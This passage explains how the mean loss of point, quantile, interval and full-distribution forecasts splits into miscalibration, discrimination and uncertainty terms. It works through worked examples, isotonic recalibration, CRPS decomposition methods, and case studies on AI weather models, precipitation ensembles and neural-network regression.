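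To split a loss, one has to choose a loss that suits the functional. A loss is consistent for T if the true value of T always has the lowest expected loss, and strictly consistent if every other forecast does worse. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and the pinball loss at level α is consistent for the α-quantile. Delong and Wüthrich note that, under mild conditions, the consistent losses for the mean are exactly the Bregman divergences,

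L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error.

Scoring a forecast with a loss meant for a different quantity can make a correct forecast look miscalibrated. Suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose median is 0.693. A forecast of the median has an MCB of zero under absolute error but (1 − 0.693)² = 0.094 under squared error.

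### The three terms

Let x* = T(Y | x) be the recalibrated forecast, and let x₀ be the value of T for all outcomes together. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* applies Siegert's recipe to the mean losses of x, x* and x₀. Within each group of cases with the same forecast, x* is the true value of T. Under a consistent loss, neither x nor x₀ can therefore have a lower mean loss than x*, so MCB and DSC are at least zero. If the loss is strictly consistent, MCB is zero only for calibrated forecasts, and DSC is zero only if x* always equals x₀.

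For the mean and squared error, Murphy's derivation carries over almost unchanged, because it only needs the average outcome in each group. It gives

MCB = E (x − x*)², DSC = E (x* − x₀)², UNC = variance of Y.

In the running example, where the noisy forecaster's error e again comes from N(0, 1), the terms are:

| Forecaster | Mean forecast | MCB | DSC | UNC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
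| Ideal | m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noisy | m + e | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign-reversed | −m | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The noisy and climatological forecasters have the same loss, but recalibration would improve only the noisy one. In Gatti's example, DSC is 9 for the model that forecasts 2 or 8, 0 for the model that forecasts 5 for everyone, and 11 for the true means. The model that forecasts 2 or 8 falls 2 short of the true means because it gives the same forecast to cases with different means.

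For quantiles, MCB is not a squared distance. It also depends on how many outcomes fall between the forecast quantile and the correct one. Take a forecaster who knows m but issues N(m, 4). Her mean forecast is m, so it is perfectly calibrated. Her 0.9 quantile is m + 2.56, whereas the correct one is m + 1.28, and 99.5% of outcomes fall below it instead of 90%. With the pinball loss doubled, so that it equals the absolute error at the median, the terms for the 0.9 quantile are:

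| Forecast distribution | MCB | DSC | UNC | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(m, 1) | 0 | 0.145 | 0.496 | 0.351 |
| N(m, 4) | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.496 | 0.516 |

Her mean forecast is as good as the ideal forecaster's, but her quantile forecast is worse than a constant, which an evaluator who looked only at the mean would miss.

### Overall bias and the remainder

Some miscalibration is easy to remove, because the forecasts are simply too high or too low by the same amount everywhere. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* separates this part by adding a constant c to every forecast. For the mean, c makes the average forecast equal the average outcome. For the α-quantile, c makes a share α of all outcomes fall at or below the forecast. The improvement in loss is the unconditional part of MCB, and whatever miscalibration remains is the conditional part:

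MCB = MCBᵤ + MCB꜀.

Under squared error, MCBᵤ is the square of the average bias. If the noisy forecaster also added 1 to every forecast, her mean squared error would be 3, with MCBᵤ = 1, MCB꜀ = 0.5, DSC = 0.5 and UNC = 2.

Both parts are nonnegative for squared error and the pinball loss, but shifting an unbiased forecast can lower some other consistent losses. Adding a constant may also make no sense for bounded outcomes, since it can take a probability above 1. When the forecast error is independent of the forecast, as textbook regression models assume, MCB꜀ is zero and overall bias is the only possible miscalibration of a mean or quantile forecast.

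### Pooling for means and medians

The PAV algorithm, which averages outcomes that are out of order, extends to other functionals. Instead of taking the average of each pooled block, one takes the value of T. Five days of temperature forecasts show the difference:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Outcome | 11 | 17 | 12 | 13 | 20 |
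| PAV for the mean | 11 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| PAV for the median | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 20 |

For the mean, 17 and 12 are out of order, so PAV replaces both with 14.5. That is higher than the next value, 13, so all three days form one block with mean 14. For the median, any number from 12 to 17 is a median of the first two values. Taking the lowest gives 12, which is below 13, so the algorithm stops. Taking the highest would give 13 on all three days. Both solutions have the same total absolute error of 5, so the terms don't depend on this choice.

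| Loss | MCBᵤ | MCB꜀ | DSC | UNC | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, for the mean | 0.36 | 5.44 | 8.64 | 11.44 | 8.60 |
| Absolute error, for the median | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 2.60 |

As with yes-or-no events, the estimated MCB and DSC can't be negative, but they are too high on average. In 400 simulated cases of the running example, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* found an MCB of 0.092 for the ideal mean forecast, whose true MCB is zero.

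Like the forecaster who swaps rain and no rain, the sign-reversed forecaster has a DSC of zero under the monotonicity assumption. Without that assumption, her MCB is 4, her DSC is 1 and her UNC is 2, which gives a mean squared error of 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. The best nondecreasing function of her forecast −m is the constant 0, which has a mean squared error of 2. Her isotonic terms are therefore 5 − 2 = 3 for MCB, zero for DSC and 2 for UNC.

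PAV estimates the size of the miscalibration but doesn't test whether it is real. A mean forecast x is calibrated exactly when (Y − x)h(x) averages zero for every function h for which the average exists. Nobody can check every h, and tests that use several fixed functions lose power as the number of functions grows. Gatti therefore uses one part of the data to find a function that exposes miscalibration, by fitting a sequence of small decision trees to the errors. The test then applies that function to fresh data. It detected miscalibration with high power on a synthetic motor insurance dataset.

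### A general R squared

In regression, R² is the share of the outcomes' variance that a model explains. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* generalises it to

R* = (DSC − MCB)/UNC,

which equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's mean loss to that of the best constant. With squared error and a model fitted by least squares, R* is the ordinary R². With the pinball loss, it is a measure called R¹ from quantile regression. R* lies between 0 and 1 when the model minimises the same loss on the same data and could have chosen a constant. On new data it can be negative, because MCB may exceed DSC.

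The split shows why forecasts differ in R². On a small textbook dataset, a straight line fitted to the mean has an R² of 0.779, and one fitted to the median has 0.725. Both lines rank the cases identically, so PAV turns them into the same recalibrated forecast and they have the same DSC, 10.593 out of a UNC of 12. The difference in R² comes entirely from miscalibration, which is about 1.2 for the mean line and 1.9 for the median line.

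In a real example, two ecological models predicted the logarithm of butterfly population size:

| Model | Mean squared error | MCB | DSC | UNC | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 0.263 | 0.031 | 0.461 | 0.693 | 0.62 |
| Ridge regression | 0.224 | 0.033 | 0.502 | 0.693 | 0.68 |

Ridge regression is a linear model that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting. The null model is evidently not a constant forecast, since its DSC is two thirds of UNC. The two models are about equally well calibrated, and ridge regression scores better because its discrimination is higher.

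For quantiles, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* examines the Bank of England's forecasts of consumer price inflation since 2004. One quarter ahead, the 0.75 quantile forecast had a mean loss of 0.331, with an MCB of 0.130, a DSC of 0.497 and a UNC of 0.698. Only 0.009 of the MCB was overall bias. These terms give an R* of 0.53, but R* fell as the horizon lengthened and was negative from four quarters ahead. Pohle had earlier estimated the terms without requiring a monotone correction, and found that DSC rose at the two longest horizons. His fitted corrections fell in places as the forecast rose, so the higher DSC looks more like overfitting than information about the distant future.

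Insurers often measure discrimination with the Gini index, which depends on how unequal the predictions are. Delong and Wüthrich show that the index amounts to a loss whose weights depend on the model being evaluated. The index can therefore score two models with different losses, so its ranking may mislead. DSC avoids this problem because it uses the same loss for every model.

### Why variance can't be calibrated alone

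Treating the forecast variance in the same way fails even for perfect forecasts. The ideal forecaster in the running example always issues a variance of 1, so grouping cases by forecast variance puts all of them into one group, where the outcomes have a variance of 2. The ideal forecaster therefore fails the check, while the climatological forecaster, who always issues N(0, 2), passes. The standard deviation and the interquartile range have the same problem.

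Calibration works for means and quantiles because merging two groups with the same mean, or the same quantile, leaves that value unchanged. Merging two groups with the same variance increases the variance if their means differ. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) describes an extreme example in which Y is always 0 for half of the cases and always 1 for the other half. The variance is 0 within each half but 0.25 across all outcomes.

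Noarov and Roth prove that, under mild conditions, correct forecasts of a functional T are always calibrated if and only if T has a strictly consistent loss. If T has such a loss and takes the same value in two groups, that value minimises the expected loss in each group and therefore in the merged group, so it is also T's value there. But merging two groups with equal variances and different means gives a larger variance, so no loss is strictly consistent for variance alone, and the three-term split has no version for it.

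*Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) fixes this by grouping cases jointly by forecast mean and variance. Among the cases in which the ideal forecaster issues mean m and variance 1, the outcomes do have variance 1. A user can then derive conservative prediction intervals. For example, at most a quarter of the outcomes in each group can lie two or more forecast standard deviations from the mean. Expected shortfall, a financial risk measure that averages the losses beyond a quantile, likewise needs to be calibrated jointly with that quantile.

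### Binning by predicted variance

A popular check for regression models seems to fall into the same trap but doesn't. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, call a model with predicted mean μ and variance σ² calibrated if

E[(Y − μ)² | σ²] = σ².

The left-hand side is the squared error around the predicted mean, not the variance of the outcomes. It equals 1 for the ideal forecaster, so she meets the condition. In effect, σ² is a mean forecast of the outcome (Y − μ)². The condition is therefore ordinary mean calibration for that outcome, and the squared-error split applies.

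Levi and colleagues use an example to show why they wanted a stricter test than uniform PIT values. Outcomes follow N(0, 1), and the forecaster issues a Cauchy distribution centred at 0 whose scale is the absolute value of an independent draw from N(0, 1). The scale is unrelated to the outcome, yet the PIT values are exactly uniform because the ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a standard Cauchy distribution.

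Their own check also misses some errors because it groups cases only by variance. The earlier forecast N(m + 1, 2) overstates both the mean and the variance, but it passes because its mean squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 equals its stated variance. Grouping cases by both mean and variance would reveal both errors.

The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap between the root mean squared error and the root of the mean predicted variance across bins of cases. The cases are sorted by predicted standard deviation and divided into equal bins. ENCE depends on the number of bins, according to *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023). For a calibrated model with normal errors and 10,000 cases, chance alone gives an expected ENCE of about 1.8% with ten bins and 5.6% with a hundred. The paper suggests computing ENCE with several different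 numbers of bins, plotting it against the square root of the number of bins, and checking whether the fitted line has an intercept of zero.

ENCE is still used, but it does not seem to measure sharpness, since N(m, 1) and N(0, 2) both have a true ENCE of zero. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) nevertheless describes it as capturing sharpness as well as accuracy. Levi and colleagues also measure how much the predicted standard deviations vary, and prefer more variation. But this measure is zero for the ideal forecaster, and a model could raise it by adding noise to its predicted standard deviations. The DSC of σ² as a forecast of the squared error seems a better companion to ENCE, because it rewards only variation that matches real differences in error.

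### The interval score

A central 90% prediction interval consists of two quantile forecasts, ℓ at level 0.05 and u at level 0.95. If a is the intended probability of missing the outcome, here 0.1, the interval score is

IS = (u − ℓ) + (2/a)(ℓ − y)₊ + (2/a)(y − u)₊,

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It equals the sum of the two pinball losses times 2/a. An interval from 17 to 23 degrees costs 6 if it contains the outcome. If the outcome is 25 degrees, it costs 6 + 20 × 2 = 46.

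Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, were the first to split this score. The recalibrated interval runs between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of the outcome given both endpoints of the forecast, and the constant interval runs between the same quantiles of all outcomes. Because they condition on two numbers, they estimate the recalibrated interval with isotonic distributional regression instead of PAV. One interval counts as higher than another if both of its endpoints are at least as high. Nested intervals are not ordered, so they contribute less to the fit. The method needs at least about 500 cases and intervals that are mostly ordered.

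They tried it on 1,000 simulated cases of the running example. The ideal forecaster scored 4.23, the climatological forecaster 5.92 and the sign-reversed forecaster 14.55. The estimated DSC of the sign-reversed forecaster was zero, for the same reason as under squared error. Without the ordering assumption, its true DSC would be 1.71, the same as the ideal forecaster's.

Practitioners usually compare intervals by checking their coverage and then preferring the shorter ones, but this doesn't measure how far outcomes fall outside the intervals. On 2,178 test cases from a bike-sharing system in Washington, Allen and colleagues compared two neural networks whose 90% intervals both covered 90% of outcomes and had the same average length, 0.59. Their interval scores were 0.79 and 0.93. Since the lengths were equal, the difference came entirely from the penalties for misses, which averaged 0.20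 for the first network and 0.34 for the second.

Allen and colleagues suggest that shorter auto-calibrated intervals have better scores. The earlier example of calm and stormy days contradicts this if "shorter" means shorter on average. The climatological intervals in that example are auto-calibrated and shorter on average than the ideal forecaster's, but their expected interval score is worse (11.0 versus 3.7) because they miss most stormy outcomes by a wide margin.

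All eight methods in their comparison had a positive MCB on all three datasets, and they conclude that none was isotonically calibrated. A positive estimate alone does not show this, because even the ideal forecaster has one in a finite sample. The smallest dataset had only 433 test cases, fewer than they recommend.

### AI forecasts of record weather

Splitting the loss of mean forecasts has helped explain a disagreement about whether AI weather models can predict extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, with HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model. The comparison used forecasts from 708 start times in 2022, for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead, at grid points on all land outside Antarctica. An outcome was extreme if it broke the 1979–2017 record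 for heat, cold or wind at that place in that month.

The first measure was the mean squared error over the cases in which a record fell. HRES generally scored best on it, but it leaves out false alarms and so rewards a forecaster for always predicting records. The second measure, a threshold-weighted squared error, is consistent for the mean. It covers all cases but counts only what happens beyond the record. Under this measure, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at the longer lead times.

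The models make opposite kinds of error, as the results for heat records show:

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per actual record | False alarms' share of the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |

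Developers usually train AI weather models to minimise squared or absolute error, which favours forecasts near the middle of the distribution over predictions of records. The weighted loss also treats missed records and false alarms unequally. The loss is 1 if the forecast is 1 degree below the record and the outcome is 1 degree above it, but 3 if those two values are swapped.

Biegert and colleagues then split the weighted loss with PAV. DSC was similar for all four models, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. MCB differed much more. HRES's MCB rose steeply with lead time and became far larger than any AI model's, while Aurora's tended to be the lowest. So HRES scored badly because its forecasts were miscalibrated as means, not because they held much less information about coming records.

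It is debatable whether this should count against HRES, which produces one possible course of the weather rather than an average over many. In the running example, a forecaster who knows m but issues a random draw from N(m, 1) as her mean forecast has an MCB of 0.5 and a DSC of 0.5, the same as the noisy forecaster. Users who need the expected temperature should recalibrate such a forecast first. This loss is unsuitable for ranking models when a missed heatwave does more harm than a false alarm.

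Biegert and colleagues fitted PAV separately at each grid point, where records are rare, so chance probably inflates both MCB and DSC. They report no uncertainty for either term. The large gap in MCB between HRES and the AI models is therefore more convincing than the small differences in DSC.

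## Splitting the continuous ranked probability score

Means, quantiles and intervals each describe part of a forecast distribution, while the CRPS evaluates the whole distribution. The published decompositions of the average CRPS share the same uncertainty term (UNC) and differ only in how they measure miscalibration (MCB). Once MCB is defined, the discrimination term follows as DSC = MCB + UNC − CRPS.

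Five days of temperature forecasts show how far the splits can disagree. They have the same centres and outcomes as the earlier example for means and medians, but each forecast now gives probability ½ to each of two temperatures:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 8 or 12 | 10 or 14 | 12 or 16 | 14 or 18 | 16 or 20 |
| Outcome | 11 | 17 | 12 | 13 | 20 |
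| CRPS | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The mean CRPS is 1.80. The constant forecast, which gives each of the five outcomes probability 1/5, has a mean CRPS of 1.84. DSC therefore exceeds MCB by 0.04 under every method of splitting the score, but the sizes of the two terms depend on the method.

### Grouping identical forecasts

In 2005, Candille and Talagrand extended Murphy's split in the most direct way, by replacing each forecast with the distribution of the outcomes that followed that exact forecast. MCB then measures the departure from auto-calibration. This would be the ideal split with unlimited data and repeated forecasts.

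No forecast occurs twice in the example, so the split is degenerate, with an MCB of 1.80 and a DSC of 1.84. Candille and Talagrand knew of this problem. An evaluator can avoid it by treating similar distributions as identical, but the terms then depend on what she counts as similar, just as they depend on the choice of bins in a reliability diagram.

### Hersbach's split for ensembles

Weather centres often split the score with a method that Hersbach published in 2000 for ensembles, which are forecasts made of m simulated values. The method sorts the values and uses the gaps between neighbours. For any threshold in the gap above the ℓ-th value, the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the threshold is p = ℓ/m. The method then pools the ℓ-th gap over all days, even though that gap covers different temperatures on different days.

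Let g be the average width of the gap. Let o be the share of its pooled length that lies above the outcome, which is the share of thresholds that the outcome stayed below. Murphy's algebra then gives the gap's contribution to the mean CRPS:

g(p − o)² + g·o(1 − o).

The first part counts towards MCB. Outcomes outside the ensemble add similar terms, and DSC is defined so that the components give the correct total. Hersbach acknowledged that he defined it "somewhat artificially".

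The example has one gap, 4 degrees wide, with p = ½. The part of the gap above the outcome is 1, 0, 4, 4 and 0 degrees wide on the five days, so o = 9/20 and the gap adds 4 × 0.05² = 0.01 to MCB. The outcome fell 1 degree below the ensemble on day 4 and 3 degrees above it on day 2. Outcomes on each side of the ensemble add their average distance from it times their squared frequency, which gives 1 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.16. MCB is therefore 0.17 and DSC 0.21, each about a tenth of its value under the previous method.

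Arnold and colleagues propose a modified version that handles outcomes equal to an ensemble value and also works for forecasts other than ensembles. This version drops the terms for outlying outcomes and replaces o with the width-weighted frequency of outcomes below the gap's upper end. Here that frequency is 3/5, so MCB is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 and DSC is 0.08.

Pooling across days lets errors cancel, as in a PIT histogram. Candille and Talagrand give an example in which the forecast is uniform either between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1, equally often. The outcome always falls within the forecast range but tends to be far from zero, with distribution function 1 − z² in the first case and z² in the second. The expected CRPS is 1/6, of which 1/30, or a fifth, is miscalibration. The modified Hersbach MCB is zero because the PIT values tend towards 0 in the first case and towards 1 in the second,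 and these errors cancel when pooled.

A zero MCB does not imply uniform PIT values, or vice versa. Arnold and colleagues show this with the rainfall forecasts for the two towns. In the continuous version of town A, the PIT values are exactly uniform but the modified MCB is 1/1600. In town B, the PIT values are not uniform but the modified MCB is zero.

The discrimination term (DSC) is the weaker part of the method. Suppose a forecaster issues the same forecast on two days, with equal probability on −1/2 and 1/2, and the outcomes are −1/6 and 1/6. A constant forecast can't discriminate, so DSC should be zero. Hersbach's original version gives −1/6, and the modified version gives 1/12. The modified DSC can also be negative. It is −1/8 when the forecast "1 or 2" is followed by an outcome of 3 and the forecast "0 or 3" is followed by an outcome of 0.

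### One threshold or one quantile level at a time

The CRPS is an integral of Brier scores, so an evaluator can split the Brier score at each threshold and integrate the three terms. Ferro and Fricker, among others, have done this. Arnold and colleagues use CORP at each threshold z, sorting the days by F(z). In the long run, MCB is zero exactly when the forecasts are threshold calibrated.

For the five days, this gives an MCB of 0.77 and a DSC of 0.81. But the recalibrated probabilities for day 1 don't form a valid distribution, because they fall as the threshold rises. At 12.5 degrees, only the forecast for day 1 has F(z) = 1, and that day's outcome was below 12.5, so its recalibrated probability is 100%. At 15 degrees, the forecasts for days 1 and 2 both have F(z) = 1, and PAV pools them with days 3 and 4. The outcome was below 15 on three of these four days, so the recalibrated probability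 for each of them, including day 1, is 75%.

The other method is to split the pinball loss at each quantile level, as for a single quantile forecast, and integrate the resulting terms over levels. MCB is then zero if the forecasts are quantile calibrated. In the example, MCB is 1.17.

Here too the corrections can contradict each other. Suppose the 0.2-quantile forecasts for two days are 5 and 6 degrees, the 0.4-quantile forecasts are both 8, and the outcomes are 7 and 9. At level 0.2, PAV can use the outcomes as the corrected quantiles. At level 0.4 the forecasts are tied, so both days get the lower 0.4-quantile of the two outcomes, which is 7. The second day's corrected 0.2-quantile is 9, above its corrected 0.4-quantile of 7.

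### Recalibrating whole distributions

The method of Arnold and colleagues keeps the idea of Candille and Talagrand but restricts the recalibration. It works as follows:

1. Compare every pair of forecasts. As in isotonic calibration, one forecast is lower if its distribution function is never below the other's. Statisticians call this the stochastic order.
2. Find the distributions, one per case, that have the lowest mean CRPS on the record, subject to one rule. If one case has a lower forecast than another, its recalibrated distribution must also be lower, or the same.
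3. Compute the mean CRPS of these distributions. Subtracting it from the original mean score gives MCB, and subtracting it from UNC gives DSC.

Step 2 is isotonic distributional regression, which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting introduced in *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019). They proved that exactly one set of distributions solves the problem. In the long run, MCB is zero exactly when the forecasts are isotonically calibrated.

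In the five-day example the forecasts rise from day 1 to day 5, and every pair is ordered. One can then find the solution by running PAV at each threshold on whether the outcome was at or below it, always with the days in the same order:

| Threshold | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 to 13 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 13 to 17 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0 |
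| 17 to 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, the outcome was at most 12 degrees on day 3 but not on day 2. A warmer forecast cannot be given a higher probability of a cold outcome, so PAV gives both days ½. Each column is a proper distribution function. The recalibrated forecast for day 4 is 13 degrees with probability ⅔ and 17 degrees with probability ⅓.

These distributions have a mean CRPS of 0.63, so MCB is 1.17 and DSC is 1.21. As in CORP, neither term can be negative, because the original and constant forecasts both satisfy the rule in step 2.

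All the methods together give the following for the five days:

| Method | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|
| Candille–Talagrand | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Isotonic | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Quantile levels | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Thresholds | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hersbach, original | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Hersbach, modified | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Five days are far too few for a real evaluation. The recalibrated forecasts for days 1 and 5 clearly overfit, since they put all their probability on the actual outcome. The isotonic terms are biased upward, as they are in CORP. *Statistical methods for probabilistic forecasts of real-valued outcomes* (Walz, 2024) lists an R package, isodisregSD, that computes the split.

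### Five properties of a good split

Arnold and colleagues judge a split of the mean score by five properties:

1. It is exact, so that MCB − DSC + UNC equals the mean score.
2. None of the three terms is ever negative.
3. It is not degenerate. A degenerate split attributes the entire mean score to MCB whenever all the forecasts are distinct.
4. DSC is zero if the forecast is the same in every case.
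5. UNC depends only on the outcomes.

The last column of the table shows how the computing work grows with the number of cases n:

| Method | Exact | Nonnegative | Not degenerate | Constant forecast has DSC = 0 | UNC from outcomes only | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candille–Talagrand | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | n |
| Isotonic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | n² |
| Thresholds | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | at least n² log n |
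| Quantile levels | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | at least n² log n |
| Hersbach (both versions) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | n |

Three methods satisfy all five properties, so the properties alone don't favour the isotonic method. The argument for it is that it corrects whole distributions, never produces an invalid one, and measures a stricter kind of calibration. Arnold and colleagues argue that the strictest kind, auto-calibration, can't be used because a split based on it inevitably degenerates.

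The isotonic method requires comparing all pairs of forecasts, which is about a billion comparisons for the paper's largest dataset of 45,730 cases. The paper recommends the method for up to roughly 100,000 cases. For larger datasets, it describes Hersbach's split, preferably in the modified version, as a viable option for ensembles of moderate size.

The isotonic method also works for versions of the CRPS that give some thresholds or quantile levels more weight than others. Biegert and colleagues point out that it could split a threshold-weighted CRPS for weather extremes, though they split only the squared error. The method can't split the logarithmic score, because the recalibrated distributions are discrete and have no density. Arnold and colleagues know of no other recalibration method that would offer the same guarantees for that score.

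### Forecasts whose distribution functions cross

Only the ordering restricts the recalibration. If no two forecasts are ordered, the rule in step 2 never applies, each recalibrated forecast becomes a point mass at its own outcome, and the split is as degenerate as Candille and Talagrand's.

Normal distributions easily cause this problem. Take two forecasts with means μ and ν and standard deviations σ and τ. Their distribution functions are equal where (z − μ)/σ = (z − ν)/τ. If the standard deviations differ, this happens at exactly one point,

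z = (μτ − νσ)/(τ − σ),

and the functions cross there. Two normal forecasts are therefore ordered only if their variances are equal, which almost never happens when a model estimates a separate variance for each case.

Often, though, the crossing is far from any outcome. The forecasts N(20, 4) and N(25, 9) cross at 10 degrees, where both give colder temperatures a probability of less than one in a million. If all the outcomes lie between 12 and 35 degrees, N(20, 4) is the lower forecast throughout that range.

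Arnold and colleagues therefore truncate the forecasts. They start with the lowest and highest outcomes as limits and move all forecast probability beyond a limit onto that limit. This cannot raise the CRPS, because every outcome lies within the limits. If it lowers the mean CRPS by a thousandth or more, they move both limits outward by 1% of the original range and truncate the original forecasts again. For rainfall, the lower limit is zero. Two normal forecasts are then ordered whenever their distribution functions cross outside the limits. For more complicated distributions, they compare the functions at 5,000 evenly spaced thresholds.

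In one case study, a method issued normal forecasts with a different variance each time, so no pair of forecasts was ordered. After truncation, about 90% or more of the pairs were ordered, depending on the dataset.

Truncation has two drawbacks: the three terms add up to the truncated score, which can be up to 0.1% lower than the original, and errors far out in the tails no longer count. Arnold and colleagues consider the second drawback acceptable because other researchers doubt that the mean CRPS can distinguish how forecasts behave in the tails. They also prove that the truncated MCB is at most the untruncated isotonic MCB, and that it can fall below the threshold method's MCB by no more than the tolerance of 0.1% of the score.

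They show that using a looser definition of "lower" instead of truncation doesn't work, because auto-calibrated forecasts could then count as miscalibrated and MCB could be negative.

Truncation doesn't help if forecasts cross in the middle of the outcomes. Suppose the daily return on an investment always has mean zero, but its volatility changes. A forecaster knows the volatility and issues N(0, σ²) with a different σ each day. All her distribution functions cross at zero, so no two forecasts are ordered, even after truncation. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the isotonic MCB equals her entire CRPS. Arnold and colleagues suggest averaging the isotonic terms with those of the threshold or quantile method for more robustness. Here the threshold method alone is safer, because any weight on the isotonic terms keeps part of the error.

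### What a single reported number means

On real data, the choice of method matters almost as much as in the five-day example. Arnold and colleagues applied the splits to the Frankfurt precipitation ensemble mentioned earlier and to two standard machine learning datasets, on house prices in Boston and the quality of wines. The forecasts for these datasets come from EasyUQ, a method that uses isotonic distributional regression to turn a neural network's single-valued predictions into distributions. The MCB values were:

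| | Frankfurt | Boston | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candille–Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.072 |
| Quantile levels | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Thresholds | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.068 |
| Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| *Mean CRPS* | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| *UNC* | 1.21 | 4.76 | 0.43 |

Part of this pattern follows from the earlier theorem, which ranks auto-calibration first, isotonic calibration second, and threshold and quantile calibration last. Methods higher in that order can adjust the forecasts more freely and so reach a lower score after recalibration, which makes their MCB at least as large as that of the methods below them. The order of the threshold and quantile methods reverses for the wine data, which the theorem allows because it does not rank one above the other. The theorem does not cover Hersbach's split, whose MCB was the lowest for the first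 two datasets but higher than the isotonic MCB for the wine data.

A paper that reports only an MCB of 0.08 for the Frankfurt ensemble implies that miscalibration causes about a tenth of the loss, while the isotonic method gives the same forecasts an MCB of 0.34, or 45% of the loss. DSC rises by the same amount, from 0.54 to 0.80. Both MCB values are valid, but they measure departures from different kinds of calibration. MCBs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same method, preferably on records of similar length.

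The theorem also implies that an isotonic MCB of zero rules out miscalibration under the threshold and quantile methods, but a forecast with an MCB of zero under either of those methods may still be miscalibrated under the isotonic one.

A forecasting centre can also explain a change in its CRPS without these splits. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, describe a tool from the European weather centre that approximates the forecasts and observations with a normal model for each location and lead time. The centre can then trace a change in the score to a few quantities, such as the mean and variance of the forecast error. The quality of the explanation depends on how well the normal model fits, and it fits temperature better than rainfall.

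### Precipitation in four cities

Arnold and colleagues used the isotonic split to compare forecasts of 24-hour precipitation at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, from one to five days ahead. The raw forecast was the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 model runs: one at high resolution, a control run at lower resolution, and 50 runs with slightly altered starting conditions. They compared it with five statistical corrections, fitted to data from 2007 to 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016.

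A plot with MCB on one axis and DSC on the other shows the results. UNC is the same for all methods at a given place, so methods with equal CRPS lie on the same diagonal line. Readers can see which method scores best and whether methods with equal scores differ in calibration and discrimination.

The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. For Frankfurt one day ahead, its isotonic DSC was 0.80 out of a UNC of 1.21. The corrections improved the CRPS considerably, but they differed in how:

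- Two of them, ensemble model output statistics and a censored logistic regression, issue distributions with a fixed shape. They had the highest DSC among the corrections but also a higher MCB.
- Bayesian model averaging and two versions of isotonic distributional regression are more flexible. They had a lower MCB but also a lower DSC.

Scores got worse with lead time at all four cities because discrimination fell. This is expected, since statistical corrections can keep a five-day forecast calibrated, but it still contains less information about the weather than a shorter-range one.

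### Neural network regression

The second comparison covers eight machine learning datasets and seven ways of producing a predictive distribution from a neural network. Researchers usually compare such methods by the logarithmic score, which requires a density. Arnold and colleagues describe the existing measures of calibration and discrimination as ad hoc.

Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with some units randomly switched off, had high discrimination but poor calibration. The Laplace method, which approximates uncertainty in the network's weights by a normal distribution, was better calibrated but discriminated less. EasyUQ and conformal prediction, which learn only from earlier predictions and outcomes, had low MCB throughout and often the best CRPS. The simplest method, a normal distribution with the same variance in every case, did surprisingly well, with both terms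 typically small.

Smoothing the EasyUQ and conformal distributions made little difference, except for EasyUQ on the wine data. Wine quality takes only ten values, so a distribution confined to those values has an advantage over a smooth one.

In both studies, the methods with high discrimination also tend to have high miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, which is plausible, but some of it may come from the estimation. Overfitting in the recalibration step adds the same amount to MCB and DSC, so it doesn't affect the ranking by CRPS. It is worse when fewer forecasts are ordered. The normal forecasts with a fixed variance are all ordered, so they leave the least room for overfitting, and both of their terms are small. Reporting the share of ordered pairs for every method would help readers judge how much of the trade-off is real.

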